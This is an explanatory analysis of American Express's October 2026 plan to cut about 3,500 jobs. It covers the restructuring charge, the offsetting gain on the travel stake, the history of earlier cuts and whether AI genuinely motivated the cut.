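# American Express's October 2026 plan to cut about 3,500 jobs

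## What did American Express announce?

American Express is a New York financial company that issues credit and charge cards and runs the network that carries their payments. Separate companies usually do these two jobs. When someone pays with a Visa card from Chase, for example, Chase lends the money and Visa carries the transaction between the bank and the shop. American Express does both on most of its own cards. American Express' *Q4 2025 Earnings Tables* show $37.4 billion in "discount revenue" for 2025, the share of each purchase that merchants give up to accept the card, plus $10.0 billion in card fees and $23.2 billion in interest on loans. After the company's own interest costs, total revenue for the year was a record $72 billion, according to American Express' *AXP 2026 Chairmans Letter to Shareholders* (2026).

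A business like this needs large staffs in customer service, technology, risk control and travel booking. At the end of 2025 it employed about 76,800 people, with about 25,900 in the United States and 50,900 abroad (Rogers, 2026, *American Express to make job cuts as AI revolution ramps up*). Headcount seems to have risen a little since then, because a spokesperson put it at roughly 78,000 in October 2026. That fits what chief executive Stephen Squeri said in July, when he described the company as still adding customer service representatives, though fewer than before, and working through a backlog of technology projects (Adams, 2026, *How AI is changing work at Amex*).

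On Friday 23 October 2026, American Express said it would eliminate about 5% of its jobs worldwide. A spokesperson put the number at about 3,500. The two figures came from different people through separate channels and don't quite match.

### The order of events on 23 October

American Express (2025) had scheduled its third-quarter earnings call for that day the previous December, with a start time of 8:30 a.m. Eastern. The company released its written results first, at about 7:00 a.m. Revenue was a record $20.1 billion, up 9% from a year earlier, and profit rose 28% to $3.71 billion.

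The third-quarter results also contained the first public sign of the cut, a $336 million restructuring charge. 24/7 Wall St.'s *American Express Q3 2026* (2026) noted that the company left this charge out of its adjusted earnings per share, a profit figure that excludes one-off items. A company books a restructuring charge, mostly for severance pay, when it commits to a reorganisation and before the people have left. An attentive reader could therefore have known at seven o'clock that a reorganisation was coming. Because the charge fell in the quarter that ended on 30 September, the plan must have been firm enough for the company to estimate its cost at least three weeks before the public heard of it.

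Not every news report led with the job cuts, or even mentioned them. *American Express profit jumps as customers stick with the $895 Platinum Card* (Sweet, 2026), an Associated Press story, was about cardholders accepting a $200 fee increase. The version timed 8:48 a.m. Eastern, eighteen minutes into the call, doesn't mention jobs, although the agency had interviewed the finance chief, Christophe Le Caillec. A Reuters story last updated that same minute, which KSL ran as *AmEx lifts 2026 profit forecast, plans to cut 5% of workforce* (2026), gave the percentage but not the number of jobs.

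On the call, Squeri linked the $336 million charge the company had taken to its expected elimination of approximately 5% of its positions globally. He said business was going well, but Rogers quoted him as saying "we needed to become a more agile and efficient organization". AlphaSense's *American Express Co Earnings* (2026), a research vendor's summary of the call, also links the charge to the same percentage.

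Squeri presented the cut as the result of a review. Earlier in the year he had asked his executives to rethink how they divided work among their teams, according to EconoTimes' *American Express Spokesperson Estimates About 3,500 Job Cuts* (2026). He said the new arrangement should help the company carry out its plans and free money and people for investment in the business. By this account, the 5% cut followed from the reorganisation rather than from a savings target. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and executives asked to streamline usually understand that they are expected to shrink their teams. The company also linked the plan to its growing use of AI.

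### Who gave the figure of 3,500?

Squeri gave no job count on the call, EconoTimes reported. A company spokesperson gave the figure to Banking Dive, a trade publication, the same day and put the workforce at roughly 78,000, but declined to say more.

The Wall Street Journal had the number by 11:07 a.m., when Daily Voice's local news story *American Express To Slash 3,500 Jobs In Sweeping Restructuring* (2026) credited it with the figure of "roughly 3,500 jobs." The story did not say who had told the Journal, but the obvious guess is the same press office.

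A later version of the Associated Press's earnings story, *American Express profits rise; company plans to cut workforce by 5%* (2026), described the company as "telling investors" that it would cut 5%, or about 3,500 employees. Taken literally, this means the company gave the job count on the call. But the sentence is probably a condensed account, and the reporter could easily have combined a percentage from the call with a number from the press office. EconoTimes said explicitly that Squeri gave no count, and neither Rogers nor AlphaSense includes one in their accounts of what he said.

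The percentage and the job count don't agree. The chief executive told investors the percentage, while the job count is an estimate from a spokesperson whom EconoTimes does not name.

### Does 5% come to 3,500?

The planned cut of about 3,500 jobs is slightly less than 5% of American Express's workforce. It is 4.6% of the year-end headcount of 76,800, or 4.5% of a headcount of 78,000. A 5% cut would be 3,840 or 3,900 jobs respectively, which is 340 to 400 more than planned.

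EconoTimes pointed out the mismatch between the job and percentage figures the day after the announcement, but other coverage repeated it. *American Express to cut 3,500 jobs as quarterly costs rise* (Ingham, 2026), published on 27 October, described the cuts as about 3,500 roles, "or 5 per cent of its 78,000 staff", although 3,500 is about 4.5 per cent of 78,000.

The company has not explained the difference in any of these reports, so what follows is conjecture.

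Rounding alone could explain the difference between the spokesperson's "about 3,500" jobs and Squeri's "approximately 5%" of the workforce. If "approximately 5%" covers anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, it means 3,510 to 4,290 positions in a workforce of 78,000. If "about 3,500" is rounded to the nearest five hundred, the true count is between 3,250 and 3,750, and any number from 3,510 to 3,750 would fit both statements. If the spokesperson was rounding to the nearest hundred, only 3,510 to 3,550 would fit both. The true share would then have to be almost exactly 4.5%, and Squeri would have rounded it up by about half a percentage point.

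Vacant posts could also explain the difference. Squeri spoke of positions, and if the plan removes 3,900 positions but 400 of them are empty, about 3,500 people would lose their jobs and both figures would be right. Or the spokesperson may have given a net figure, with 3,900 positions cut and 400 created in the new structure. The two speakers may also have applied the same percentage to different groups of staff. Leaving out a recently acquired business, for example, would give a smaller number of jobs.

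Rounding seems the most likely of these explanations, since the company gave both figures as approximate. The vacancy and replacement explanations describe ordinary company practices, but they require the spokesperson and the chief executive to have been counting different things, and the only sign of that is the gap between their figures. A reader who needs a single number can use 3,500, though the chief executive's percentage, taken at face value, implies a few hundred more.

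### Positions and people

Reporters used different words for Squeri's "positions". Reuters wrote of the company's "workforce", Daily Voice of "jobs", Ingham of "roles" and the Associated Press of "employees". Only "employees" plainly refers to people, and it is the furthest from Squeri's wording.

A position is a place in an organisation with a title, a budget and a manager, and usually someone holds it. When a company eliminates a position, it may dismiss the employee who holds it, move them to another post, or wait until they resign or retire and not replace them. If the position is already vacant, nobody leaves. A company can also dismiss someone without eliminating their position, for example by firing them for poor work and advertising the same job the next week.

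American Express almost certainly won't make all the cuts by leaving vacancies unfilled, because resignations won't all fall in the posts that the reorganisation makes redundant. Resignations could in principle open enough posts. If only 5% of its 78,000 employees resigned in a normal year, which would be low for a business with large call centres, 3,900 posts would open, and the company could reach its 5% cut within a year by filling none of them. But it owes no severance for vacant posts or to people who resign, so its $336 million restructuring charge suggests that it expects to pay severance to a large number of people. It has not said how many of the 3,500 cuts would involve severance.

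A company can cut thousands of jobs and shrink by much less if it keeps hiring elsewhere, as American Express has done before. On 10 January 2013 it announced that it would cut about 5,400 jobs, mainly in its travel business, as customers moved to booking online. New jobs would partly offset the cuts, according to Associated Press' *American Express to cut 5400 jobs* (2013). According to Newsday's *Amex set to cut 5,400 jobs*, the company then employed 63,500 people, so the cuts came to 8.5% of the workforce, but it expected to be only 4% to 6% smaller by the end of the year. That is a net fall of roughly 2,500 to 3,800 people, which means the company planned to fill roughly 1,600 to 2,900 jobs that year.

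In 2013, the company announced both the gross and the net cut. Neither Rogers nor EconoTimes reports a net forecast for 2026, so the effect on headcount is unclear. If 3,500 people leave and the company only replaces ordinary departures, its workforce will fall from 78,000 to 74,500, about 3% below the 76,800 it had at the end of 2025. If new hiring offsets the cut in the same proportion as the company planned in 2013, the workforce will fall by only about 1,650 to 2,450 people, to between 75,500 and 76,400, which is close to the end-of-2025 figure.

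The second case is only an illustration, because the 2013 plan moved work out of a declining travel business and the 2026 plan may not follow its proportions. Still, a small change in the year-end headcount would not show that few people had lost their jobs. Several thousand could have left while the company hired others for different work, perhaps in different countries.

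## What does the cut cost, and how does it compare with earlier ones?

American Express has given only one cost for the job cut, a $336 million restructuring charge. The charge comes to $253 million after tax, according to 卜's article *美国运通盘前下跌2.7%，刷卡消费额逊于预期，拟削减5%员工* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The $83 million difference is tax the company expects to save, because severance and similar costs reduce its taxable profit.

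The pretax charge averages $96,000 for each of the 3,500 jobs, assuming that the whole charge belongs to this cut and that every job is filled. Ingham reported that the company tied the charge to "efficiency initiatives", which could include more than job cuts. Such charges usually cover severance pay, some months of continued health cover and help with finding new work, and sometimes the cost of leaving an office lease early. The average would fall to about $86,000 if a tenth of the money went on leases and advisers, or rise to $112,000 if 500 of the jobs were vacant and only 3,000 people shared the money.

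American Express booked the charge before it announced the cut. US accounting rules allow this when a company has a standing severance policy, because it must then book the cost as soon as payment is probable and it can estimate the amount. A company that offers special one-off terms generally has to tell its staff first, so most of the charge probably reflects American Express's normal severance terms. The charge is an estimate, and the company will have to correct it if more or fewer people leave than it planned.

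The charge excludes the cost of recruiting for new posts, training people to take over departed colleagues' work and buying software. The company will record these later as ordinary expenses, and nobody outside it will be able to separate them from the rest.

### How the sale of a travel stake paid for it

On 4 May, American Express (2026) announced that it would sell its stake of about 30% in Global Business Travel Group, which arranges travel for other businesses. The buyer was Long Lake, a company backed by the investment firm General Catalyst. American Express expected to receive about $1.5 billion, which was about $975 million more than the stake's value in its accounts, before tax. The final gain was $982 million before tax and $751 million after.

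American Express also said in May that its profit forecast for the year didn't include this gain. Its executives therefore knew for months that a large one-off profit was coming, in the same year Squeri asked them to rethink how they divided up work. The company has said it used part of the gain to fund the restructuring.

American Express could easily have paid for the cut without the sale. It earned $3.71 billion in the quarter and, according to AlphaSense, returned $2.2 billion to shareholders, including $1.6 billion in share buybacks. The gain from the sale mattered more for its effect on reported earnings. The charge alone would have reduced earnings per share by about 37 cents, but with the gain in the same quarter, reported earnings per share rose 31%.

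Removing both items lowers earnings from the reported $5.42 a share to an adjusted $4.68. Dividing the quarter's profit by $5.42 implies about 685 million shares, which lets us calculate each item's effect per share.

| Step | Amount after tax | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | $3.71 billion | $5.42 |
| Subtract the gain on the stake | $751 million | $1.10 |
| Add back the restructuring charge | $253 million | $0.37 |
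| Adjusted profit | $3.21 billion | $4.69 |

The result is a cent above the company's figure, which rounding and the exact share count could explain. Sweet described the $4.68 as profit without the gain, but that is only half of the adjustment. Excluding only the gain, earnings would have been about $4.32 a share.

The same two items make the company's new forecast look better than it is. Morningstar's *American Express Raises Profit Outlook on Increased Member Spending* (2026), a Dow Jones story, gives the new forecast for full-year earnings as $18.30 to $18.60 a share, up from $17.30 to $17.90. That raises the middle of the range by 85 cents. The adjusted forecast is $17.60 to $17.90, which raises the middle by only 15 cents. The other 70 cents come from the stake sale, net of the charge.

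The adjusted figure still includes some unusual items. According to AlphaSense, extra legal reserves lowered it by 51 cents a share, while a one-time tax benefit added 29 cents and an update to the models that predict loan losses added 24 cents. Together, these items added 2 cents a share.

### Did operating expenses really fall?

Total expenses rose about 9% to $14.5 billion. According to Ingham, the company attributed the increase to customer engagement costs and said operating expenses, such as pay, technology and offices, fell. A fall would be odd in a quarter with a $336 million restructuring charge and higher legal reserves. The most likely explanation is that American Express recorded its gain on the travel stake as a reduction in operating expenses.

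The press reports don't specify which line of the accounts includes the gain, but arithmetic narrows it down. Revenue of $20.06 billion less expenses of $14.5 billion leaves $5.56 billion, from which American Express has to subtract the money it sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. It set aside about $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and a similar amount this year would leave roughly $4.3 billion before tax.

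The expense figure must already include the gain, because only then would the tax rate have fallen in the third quarter, as 24/7 Wall St. noted it did. If the gain is included, a profit of $3.71 billion implies a tax rate of about 13%. If it comes on top, profit before tax was about $5.2 billion and the rate was about 29%. The figures in American Express' *Q2 2026 Results* (2026) imply a rate of 24% for the previous quarter, and the 29-cent tax benefit would have lowered it in the third.

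The gain can't be in revenue either. If it were, revenue without it would have grown by less than 4%, even though spending on the cards grew by 8% and card fees grew by more. American Express has also kept a gain out of revenue before, when it recorded its 2016 gain from selling Costco customers' card loans as a reduction in expenses.

If this is right, expenses without the gain and the charge were about $15.1 billion, up roughly 14% on the year before. Analysts had expected $14.8 billion, according to 卜, so the company's apparently good result on costs may have come entirely from selling a stake in another business. That depends on whether the analysts' forecasts included the gain, which they may have, as the company had announced it in May.

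The reported fall in operating expenses is a poor measure of efficiency, because the gain was larger than the restructuring charge and the extra legal reserves combined.

### Why cut jobs in a record quarter?

Record revenue is normal at American Express, because a company that grows by around 10% a year will set a new record in most quarters outside a recession. Revenue was $17.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, $19.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $20.1 billion in the following quarter.

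Growth has slowed a little, though. Revenue rose 11% in the first quarter of 2026, according to FN2's *American Express Company earnings overview*, an automated summary of the company's results. It then rose 10% in the second quarter and 9% in the third. Part of the slowdown came from the company's decision to give up some cards it had issued to small businesses jointly with other brands. AlphaSense reports that revenue would have grown about one percentage point faster without those exits. Some of the remaining growth came from higher prices. Airline spending on the cards rose 13%, and finance chief Christophe Le Caillec told Reuters, in the story that KSL ran, that higher ticket prices were part of the reason.

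Costs are growing at least as fast as revenue, and most of the increase comes from customer engagement, the company's term for the reward points, airport lounges, hotel and restaurant credits, and payments to partner brands that it uses to attract and keep cardholders. Cutting jobs does not directly reduce these costs, which rise when people use their cards more and rose again after American Express added perks to the Platinum Card in 2025.

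Job cuts can only reduce the other part of the bill, and the company's earnings target gives it a reason to limit that part's growth. It has told investors to expect revenue to grow 10% and earnings per share to grow in the "mid-teens", or around 15%. Share buybacks close some of the gap by dividing profit among fewer shares. In the second quarter, profit rose 8% and earnings per share rose 11%, so buybacks added about three points. If they keep doing so, profit has to grow about 12% a year on revenue growth of 10%, which means costs must grow more slowly than revenue.

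American Express could spend less on perks, but customers pay an $895 annual fee to get them. AlphaSense reports that management expects these costs to grow more slowly in the fourth quarter, because the new Platinum benefits will have been in place for a full year by then. The remaining savings are easiest to find in pay and other operating costs. That would make a record quarter a natural time to cut jobs, since the company can afford the severance and has a gain to offset it. This is an inference from the targets, and Squeri did not present the cut as a way to reach 15%.

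### The anti-money-laundering penalty

On 8 October, fifteen days before the announcement, two US bank regulators fined American Express $350 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve found that the company had not maintained an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to Ingham, their findings included too few resources, inexperienced staff, weak training and gaps in internal controls. The Comptroller's office said the bank had failed to properly identify, assess and report about $13 billion in suspicious activity over the past decade. American Express neither admitted nor denied this.

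No source found for either event links the fine to the job cut, though the two amounts, $350 million and $336 million, are close. Ingham and 卜 each report both in the same article without connecting them. If anything, the regulators' findings point towards hiring, because a bank just criticised for inexperienced staff and thin resources will probably need more people in compliance, whatever it does elsewhere.

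The fine seems to have affected the quarter's results. The extra legal reserves of 51 cents a share, multiplied by 685 million shares, come to $349 million, which almost exactly matches the $350 million fine. Shareholders would bear the full amount because companies generally can't deduct government fines from taxable profit. Accounting rules also require a company to include a fine in that quarter's results if it arrives shortly after the quarter ends and concerns earlier conduct. AlphaSense doesn't say what the reserves were for, so the link is still a guess, but it would help explain why American Express could say that the fine left its 2026 forecast unchanged. The company would already have counted the fine, with the tax benefit and the loan-model update to offset it.

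American Express also said it didn't expect the cost of fixing the programme to affect its 2027 outlook. According to 卜, the regulators' orders didn't cap the company's total assets, and a cap would have hurt its growth far more than the fine.

### How much could the company save?

Neither the press coverage nor AlphaSense's summary of the call gives an expected saving. When American Express cut 7,000 jobs in 2008, it forecast savings of $1.8 billion for the following year, including about $700 million from job cuts and other staffing measures.

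The estimate below is therefore an illustration, not a company forecast. It multiplies 3,500 jobs by three possible yearly costs per job, including pay, benefits and payroll taxes. It then compares the results with yearly expenses of about $58 billion, which is four times third-quarter expenses.

| Yearly cost per job | Yearly saving | Share of yearly expenses | Time to recover the $336 million |
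|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $210 million | 0.4% | 19 months |
| $100,000 | $350 million | 0.6% | 12 months |
| $150,000 | $525 million | 0.9% | 8 months |

The middle row is close to the company average of about $109,000 per employee. American Express spent a little over $8 billion on salaries and benefits in 2024, when it had about 75,000 employees. The average for the people who leave may be different, because managers cost more and two-thirds of the staff work outside the United States, many of them in countries where pay is lower.

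All three rows are also gross figures. If the company hires 1,000 people for new posts at the same cost per person, the saving in the middle row falls from $350 million to $250 million. Squeri said the plan should free money for investment, so the company may spend some of the savings on other things instead of lowering its total expenses.

Even the highest figure is small for this company. Quarterly expenses were about $1.2 billion higher than a year earlier, and the middle estimate of $88 million in quarterly savings would cover about 7% of that increase. Card fees alone brought in over $400 million more in the third quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, which is more than the middle estimate would save in a full year. Ingham wrote that American Express was cutting jobs to offset rising costs. That may well be the aim, but a cut of this size can offset only a small part of them.

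The effect on profit is a bit larger. A saving of $350 million before tax is about $265 million after tax, or 39 cents a share, which is around 2% of the adjusted earnings the company expects for 2026. The saving could account for a useful part of the gap between 10% revenue growth and 15% earnings growth, but only for one year, because the next year's earnings would be compared with earnings that already include it.

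### How did investors react?

The shares fell, but probably not because of the job cut. At 7:34 a.m. in New York they were down 2.7% at $316.33, according to 卜. They had already lost 12% since the start of the year. Reuters later reported a 1.3% fall in volatile trading before the market opened. FN2 reports a 3.7% fall but doesn't specify which prices it compared, so it is weak evidence of the full day's move.

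IT-Times' *American Express unter Druck* (2026), a German report, attributed the pressure on American Express to slower revenue growth and the job cut in its headline. The timing makes the job cut a less likely cause. At 7:34 the restructuring charge was public, but Squeri didn't give the 5% figure until a call that began almost an hour later. Investors already had other reasons to be disappointed. Customers had spent $454 billion on their cards, when analysts expected $456.9 billion, and revenue was about $60 million short of the forecast.

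American Express shares also often fall on results days. Brian Foran, an analyst at Truist, wrote that a fall that day would be the ninth in 11 quarters in which the company had beaten expectations. He joked that investors might "short the quarter, long the rest", meaning bet against the shares on results day and own them the rest of the time. The shares fell 4.3% after each of the two previous quarterly reports (FN2), neither of which came with a job cut on this scale.

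The cut's effect on the share price would be hard to see. If investors believed the middle estimate and thought the saving would last, the saving would justify a rise of about 2%. The shares routinely move by more than that on the day the company reports results.

### Earlier job cuts

American Express has announced large job cuts several times since the financial crisis. The figures below come from its announcements, and the charges for 2008 and 2009 are the ranges it forecast at the time.

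| Announced | Jobs | Share of staff | Charge before tax | Charge per job | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 7,000 | about 10% | $370–440 million | $53,000–63,000 | Financial crisis: weaker spending and more bad loans |
| May 2009 | 4,000 | about 6% | $180–250 million | $45,000–63,000 | The recession continued |
| January 2013 | 5,400 | 8.5% | $400 million | $74,000 | Travel customers were booking online |
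| January 2015 | 4,000 | about 6% | $313 million | $78,000 | Containing costs and freeing money for growth |
| January 2016 | no figure given | – | about $400 million during 2016 | – | $1 billion cost programme as the Costco partnership ended |
| October 2026 | 3,500 | about 4.5% | $336 million | $96,000 | A more agile and efficient organisation |

The 2026 cut is the smallest of those with a published job count, both in jobs and as a share of staff. Its charge per job is the highest in nominal terms, but slightly lower than in 2013 or 2015 after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices have risen by more than 40% since January 2013, so that year's $74,000 per job is worth over $100,000 today.

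That is a little surprising for a plan meant to remove managers, who tend to receive larger severance payments because they earn more and have often worked at the company for longer. The averages can't show why, but many of the managers may work in countries with lower pay, some of the posts may be vacant, or the plan may include more junior staff than its description suggests.

The closest match is the January 2015 cut, when American Express was also profitable and described the cut in similar terms, as a way to control costs and pay for growth. Business conditions in 2008 and 2009 were very different. In mid-2009 the company was writing off US card loans at an annual rate of about 10%, and it cut jobs because it was losing money on customers who couldn't pay. In the third quarter of 2026, the share of customers behind on their payments was between 1.2% and 1.3%, where AlphaSense says it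 has been for 15 quarters in a row.

In 2026, as at least twice before, American Express took a restructuring charge in a quarter when a one-off gain would more than cover it. In the last quarter of 2014, when it booked the charge for the 2015 cut, it also made a gain of about $720 million by selling its stake in Concur, a company whose software handles business travel expenses. In the second quarter of 2016, it booked $232 million of restructuring charges and a gain of about $1.1 billion on the Costco card loans.

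This habit makes the timing of the 2026 cut less informative. American Express may have taken the charge in the third quarter because the sale of the travel stake closed then, rather than because the business or technology changed during that quarter.

### Did the earlier cuts last?

American Express gives its headcount once a year in its annual report, and the numbers show that its workforce has usually grown back.

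| End of year | Employees | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 67,700 | Last count before the financial crisis cuts |
| 2009 | 58,300 | After the cuts of 7,000 and 4,000 |
| 2012 | 63,500 | Just before the 2013 announcement |
| 2013 | 62,800 | After the cut of 5,400 |
| 2014 | about 54,000 | Business travel unit left in June |
| 2015 | about 54,000 | After the cut of 4,000 |
| 2016 | 56,400 | First year of the $1 billion cost programme |
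| 2019 | 64,500 | |
| 2021 | 64,000 | |
| 2022 | 77,300 | |
| 2025 | 76,800 | Last count before the 2026 cut |

The cuts of 2008 and 2009 had the clearest effect on headcount, which fell by 9,400 in two years, not far short of the 11,000 jobs the company had said it would eliminate. Three years later, headcount had risen by 5,200, more than half the loss.

In 2013, total headcount fell by about 1%, much less than the 4% to 6% the company had forecast.

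Headcount fell by almost 9,000 in 2014, the largest drop of all, mostly because American Express moved its business travel unit into a separate company that June. It owned the company jointly with a group of investors. The unit's employees kept their jobs but no longer counted as American Express staff. The company later became Global Business Travel Group, and American Express's stake in it helped pay for the 2026 cut.

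Headcount barely changed after the 2015 announcement, then rose by about 2,400 in the first year of a programme meant to save $1 billion. Either hiring offset the cuts, or much of the company's savings came from things other than staff.

Over any period longer than a year or two, the growth of the business has affected American Express's headcount more than the announced cuts have. In 2022, as travel and spending recovered from the pandemic, the company added about 13,300 people, nearly four times as many as it now plans to cut. The eliminated jobs themselves may not have come back. A travel agent's post that disappeared in 2013 could have made room for a programmer's in 2016, and without the cuts the totals would presumably have been higher. Headcount also changes when a company buys another business or takes on work that contractors used to do.

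## What part does AI play in the company's explanation?

Two executives explained the cut on 23 October, and only one gave AI as a reason. Squeri told analysts on the earnings call that American Express needed to be more agile and efficient. Le Caillec, the finance chief, told the business channel CNBC that the restructuring was meant to make the company "leaner, more agile, and also to prepare for AI", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Amex to cut 5 per cent of workforce 'to prepare for AI'* (2026).

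Squeri spent about ten minutes of his prepared remarks on the call discussing AI, mostly how it could tailor offers and services to each cardholder. He also mentioned that companies were using AI to raise productivity and automate processes, and Rogers quoted him as adding, "We are using AI to do all of those things too." Although American Express wanted to become more efficient, Squeri didn't connect that goal to its use of AI in the remarks that reporters quoted. He described the cut as a change to the company's structure. *Amex slashes 5% as it strips out management layers* (Sellers, 2026) reported that his senior executives had instructions to focus their teams on the most critical work and remove layers that slowed decisions.

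Le Caillec linked the job cuts to automation. "You don't want to automate processes that are not optimally structured," he told CNBC, presumably because software built around a needless approval step would preserve it. American Express would therefore first remove management layers and give the remaining managers more people to supervise, then automate "in the coming quarters and the coming years".

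The two accounts are compatible and differ mainly in how much weight they give to AI. The AI reason rests on a single interview. Canadian HR Reporter and Sellers both credit CNBC for Le Caillec's words, so their articles are not independent evidence.

Le Caillec had said something similar on the July earnings call, though. He promised to keep reducing operating expenses as a share of revenue, with AI playing "a critical role", according to a transcript on the investment site Statementdog (*美國運通 (AXP) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). So he didn't come up with the link to explain the job cut. His July answer also suggests that "preparing for AI" and "controlling costs" are compatible explanations, because he regards automation as a way to control costs.

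He put annual operating expenses at $16 billion to $17 billion, excluding customer rewards and marketing, and expected them to grow by a mid-single-digit percentage in 2026. Growth of 5% would add roughly $800 million. If the job cuts saved $350 million a year, the middle estimate, they would offset more than 40% of that increase. The saving matters for the ratio that Le Caillec says he watches, even though it is small relative to the company's total expenses.

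### What the headlines made of it

News outlets described the same events as anything from good results to an AI layoff. Sweet and Morningstar covered the company's profits without mentioning AI, but both stories appeared too early to draw on the whole call. Four days later, Ingham's headline linked the cut to rising quarterly costs. PYMNTS's *Amex Plans Job Cuts, Sets AI Rules as Gen Z Spending Jumps* (2026) treated the job cuts and AI as separate news, much as Squeri did.

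The two human resources publications followed Le Caillec in treating AI as something still to come. Canadian HR Reporter put his phrase "to prepare for AI" in its headline, and the full headline on Sellers's article described the company as removing layers "to clear the way for AI".

Other headlines were less precise. *American Express To Cut 5% Of Jobs As AI Reshapes Business* (2026), from the website of the North Carolina radio station 94.5 WPTI, and Rogers's headline about job cuts "as AI revolution ramps up" both use "as", which can mean "while" or "because". Rogers attributed the cuts to AI in his opening sentence, describing them as "fueled by the technology's inexorable rise", but nothing he quoted from Squeri supports that.

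Canadian HR Reporter opened its article by reporting that Squeri told analysts the company was cutting jobs as it reorganised to make greater use of AI internally. But the article's only quotation making that connection comes from Le Caillec, who was speaking to CNBC. Someone who read only the opening sentence would think that the chief executive had given investors AI as the reason.

### Four ways a job cut can be about AI

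"AI-related" is too vague to settle which of these headlines was right. It can describe at least four situations, and an imaginary insurer with 100 claims clerks and 12 managers can illustrate each one.

- Replacement: AI already does the work. The insurer's software now settles simple claims without help, so it dismisses 30 clerks.
- Preparation: the cut makes later automation easier. The insurer dismisses four managers and merges three claims procedures into one, because it plans to install the software next year.
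- Funding: the company cuts pay to afford AI. The insurer closes an unrelated sales office and spends the money on software.
- Pretext: the company names AI to make a cut for other reasons look better. The insurer has lost customers and needs fewer clerks, but its press release credits new technology.

Naming AI as the reason for a job cut that has other causes is called AI washing. A single cut can have more than one reason. An insurer, for example, might dismiss managers to prepare for new software and use the money saved on their pay to buy it. The reason still matters to the workers, because a clerk whose work has been taken over by software will struggle to find the same job elsewhere, while a clerk dismissed because the insurer lost customers might find one at a competitor.

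### Preparation fits the company's words best

Le Caillec said the company had to restructure first and that the automation would come later, which is almost exactly a description of preparing for automation. Squeri's explanation is consistent with this, but it would make just as much sense without AI.

The explanation fits the company's words but may still be untrue, and a promise about coming years is easy to make because nobody can check it yet. The company could make the promise more credible by naming the processes it intends to automate, or by giving a budget and a date. Neither executive did so in the remarks that reporters quoted.

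The best evidence will come from the departments that lose managers. If American Express removes two layers of management from its disputes department in 2026 and software handles half of the disputes by 2028, the company's explanation will be well supported. If it cuts managers in finance and legal affairs while automating mainly in call centres, the cut will look like an ordinary reorganisation that coincided with an AI programme.

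If American Express removes managers so that it can automate, the automation may later eliminate other jobs, and the total cuts could exceed 3,500. Le Caillec didn't say this would happen, at least in the published quotations, and some companies use automation to handle more work with the same staff.

### Is the company cutting pay to fund AI?

Some evidence supports the funding explanation. Squeri said the restructuring should give the company more capacity to invest in its priorities, and AI is clearly one of them. *American Express Q2 profit rises driven by higher spending and fewer delinquencies* (Sweet, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to invest more in technology such as AI.

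But American Express was already getting that money from extra revenue. In July it raised its revenue forecast but not its profit forecast. Squeri said on the call that the company could either keep the extra revenue as profit and buy back more shares, or invest it in growth. He chose growth, including technology, attracting customers and buying the European restaurant booking platform TheFork. The company could therefore increase its AI spending that summer without a large job cut to pay for it.

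American Express spends about $5 billion a year on technology, according to Statementdog's *美國運通 (AXP) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A saving of $350 million would cover 7% of that, which would help but doesn't suggest that the spending depends on it. The company hasn't given a figure for AI alone, so it isn't clear how much of its AI budget the saving would cover.

It is also hard to say what any particular saving pays for, since the same $350 million could go to airport lounges or share buybacks. To show that the cut funded AI, the company would need a budget that moved money from pay to AI, or a forecast in which technology spending rose by about as much as pay fell. Only one outlet here, 94.5 WPTI, said outright that American Express was cutting jobs partly to invest more in AI. The station tagged the story "ai-assisted", so its summary is weak evidence of what an executive meant.

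### Is AI a pretext?

The best reason to suspect that AI is a pretext is that American Express could have explained this cut without it. Its earnings target and the gain on the travel stake could account for both the cut and its timing, and Squeri's explanation closely resembles the one the company gave in 2015. Mentioning AI makes removing managers in a record quarter sound like planning for the future, which appeals to investors more than saving money on pay.

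However, American Express made little use of AI as a supposed pretext. Squeri addressed the largest audience of investors and discussed AI in the same speech, but he still presented the cut as a matter of efficiency. Le Caillec mentioned AI, but only after "leaner" and "more agile".

Squeri had also played down AI savings in July. Darrin Peller, an analyst at Wolfe Research, asked when AI in customer service and internal work would start to produce noticeable benefits. Squeri replied that he wasn't sure how many companies had committed to AI savings that would show up in their accounts in 2026, and probably not even in 2027. If he had been planning to blame AI for a job cut in October, he would have had good reason to sound more enthusiastic. However, he may not have known the size of the cut by then, so his reply is limited evidence.

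Internal documents could settle the matter, for instance by showing that executives set a savings target first and added the AI explanation later. Without them, outsiders will have to wait and see whether the automation arrives. The evidence so far is against deliberate deception, but it can't rule out the milder possibility that the company wanted fewer managers anyway and Le Caillec mentioned a real but secondary benefit because it would interest CNBC's viewers.

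### Has AI already replaced the work?

The cut would count as replacement only if AI were doing work that the departing employees used to do. American Express has described its uses of AI in some detail, mostly in Squeri's July answer to Peller, and those uses affect different jobs from the ones it says it is targeting.

AI seems closest to reducing the number of employees in customer service. Squeri said the company had given AI tools to the people who help customers with their cards and travel bookings, and so had not needed to speed up hiring as the business grew. Adams summarised this as the company adding fewer representatives, but in the Statementdog transcript Squeri goes a little further, saying that the number of representatives "really hasn't grown", which means that new hires were roughly replacing people who left. If total headcount did rise between the end of 2025 and October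 2026, the growth probably came from other kinds of work.

Squeri expected the number of representatives to fall over time through attrition, with the company not replacing everyone who left. Call centres can shrink quickly this way because their staff turnover is usually high. Suppose a company has 10,000 representatives and AI shortens the average call by 10%. It could then handle the same calls with 9,000 people. If 15% of the representatives leave in a normal year, the company can reach 9,000 within the year by hiring 500 people instead of 1,500, without announcing a layoff or paying severance. These numbers are invented, as American Express hasn't said how many representatives it employs or how many leave each year, but the example shows how AI could reduce employment at the company without contributing to the 3,500 job cuts.

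The company had also just launched a new computer portal with built-in AI for its card service representatives. Squeri said it would reduce handle time, the time a representative spends on each customer's request. By October, according to Sellers, the company also had its first conversational voice agents, AI systems that talk with callers in ordinary speech instead of making them choose from a menu, as older phone systems do. Voice agents are a more direct substitute for representatives than the portal is, because a call that the AI resolves may need no employee. American Express hasn't published the share of calls they resolve, but because they are the company's first, they have probably not replaced many people yet.

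Another set of tools helps employees resolve complaints and disputes faster. In a dispute, a cardholder challenges a charge, perhaps because a parcel never arrived, and someone has to gather evidence from the customer and the shop before deciding who bears the cost. AI can plausibly help gather and summarise that evidence. Squeri said employees would still handle the cases that needed personal attention. The company has given no figures for the time these tools save either.

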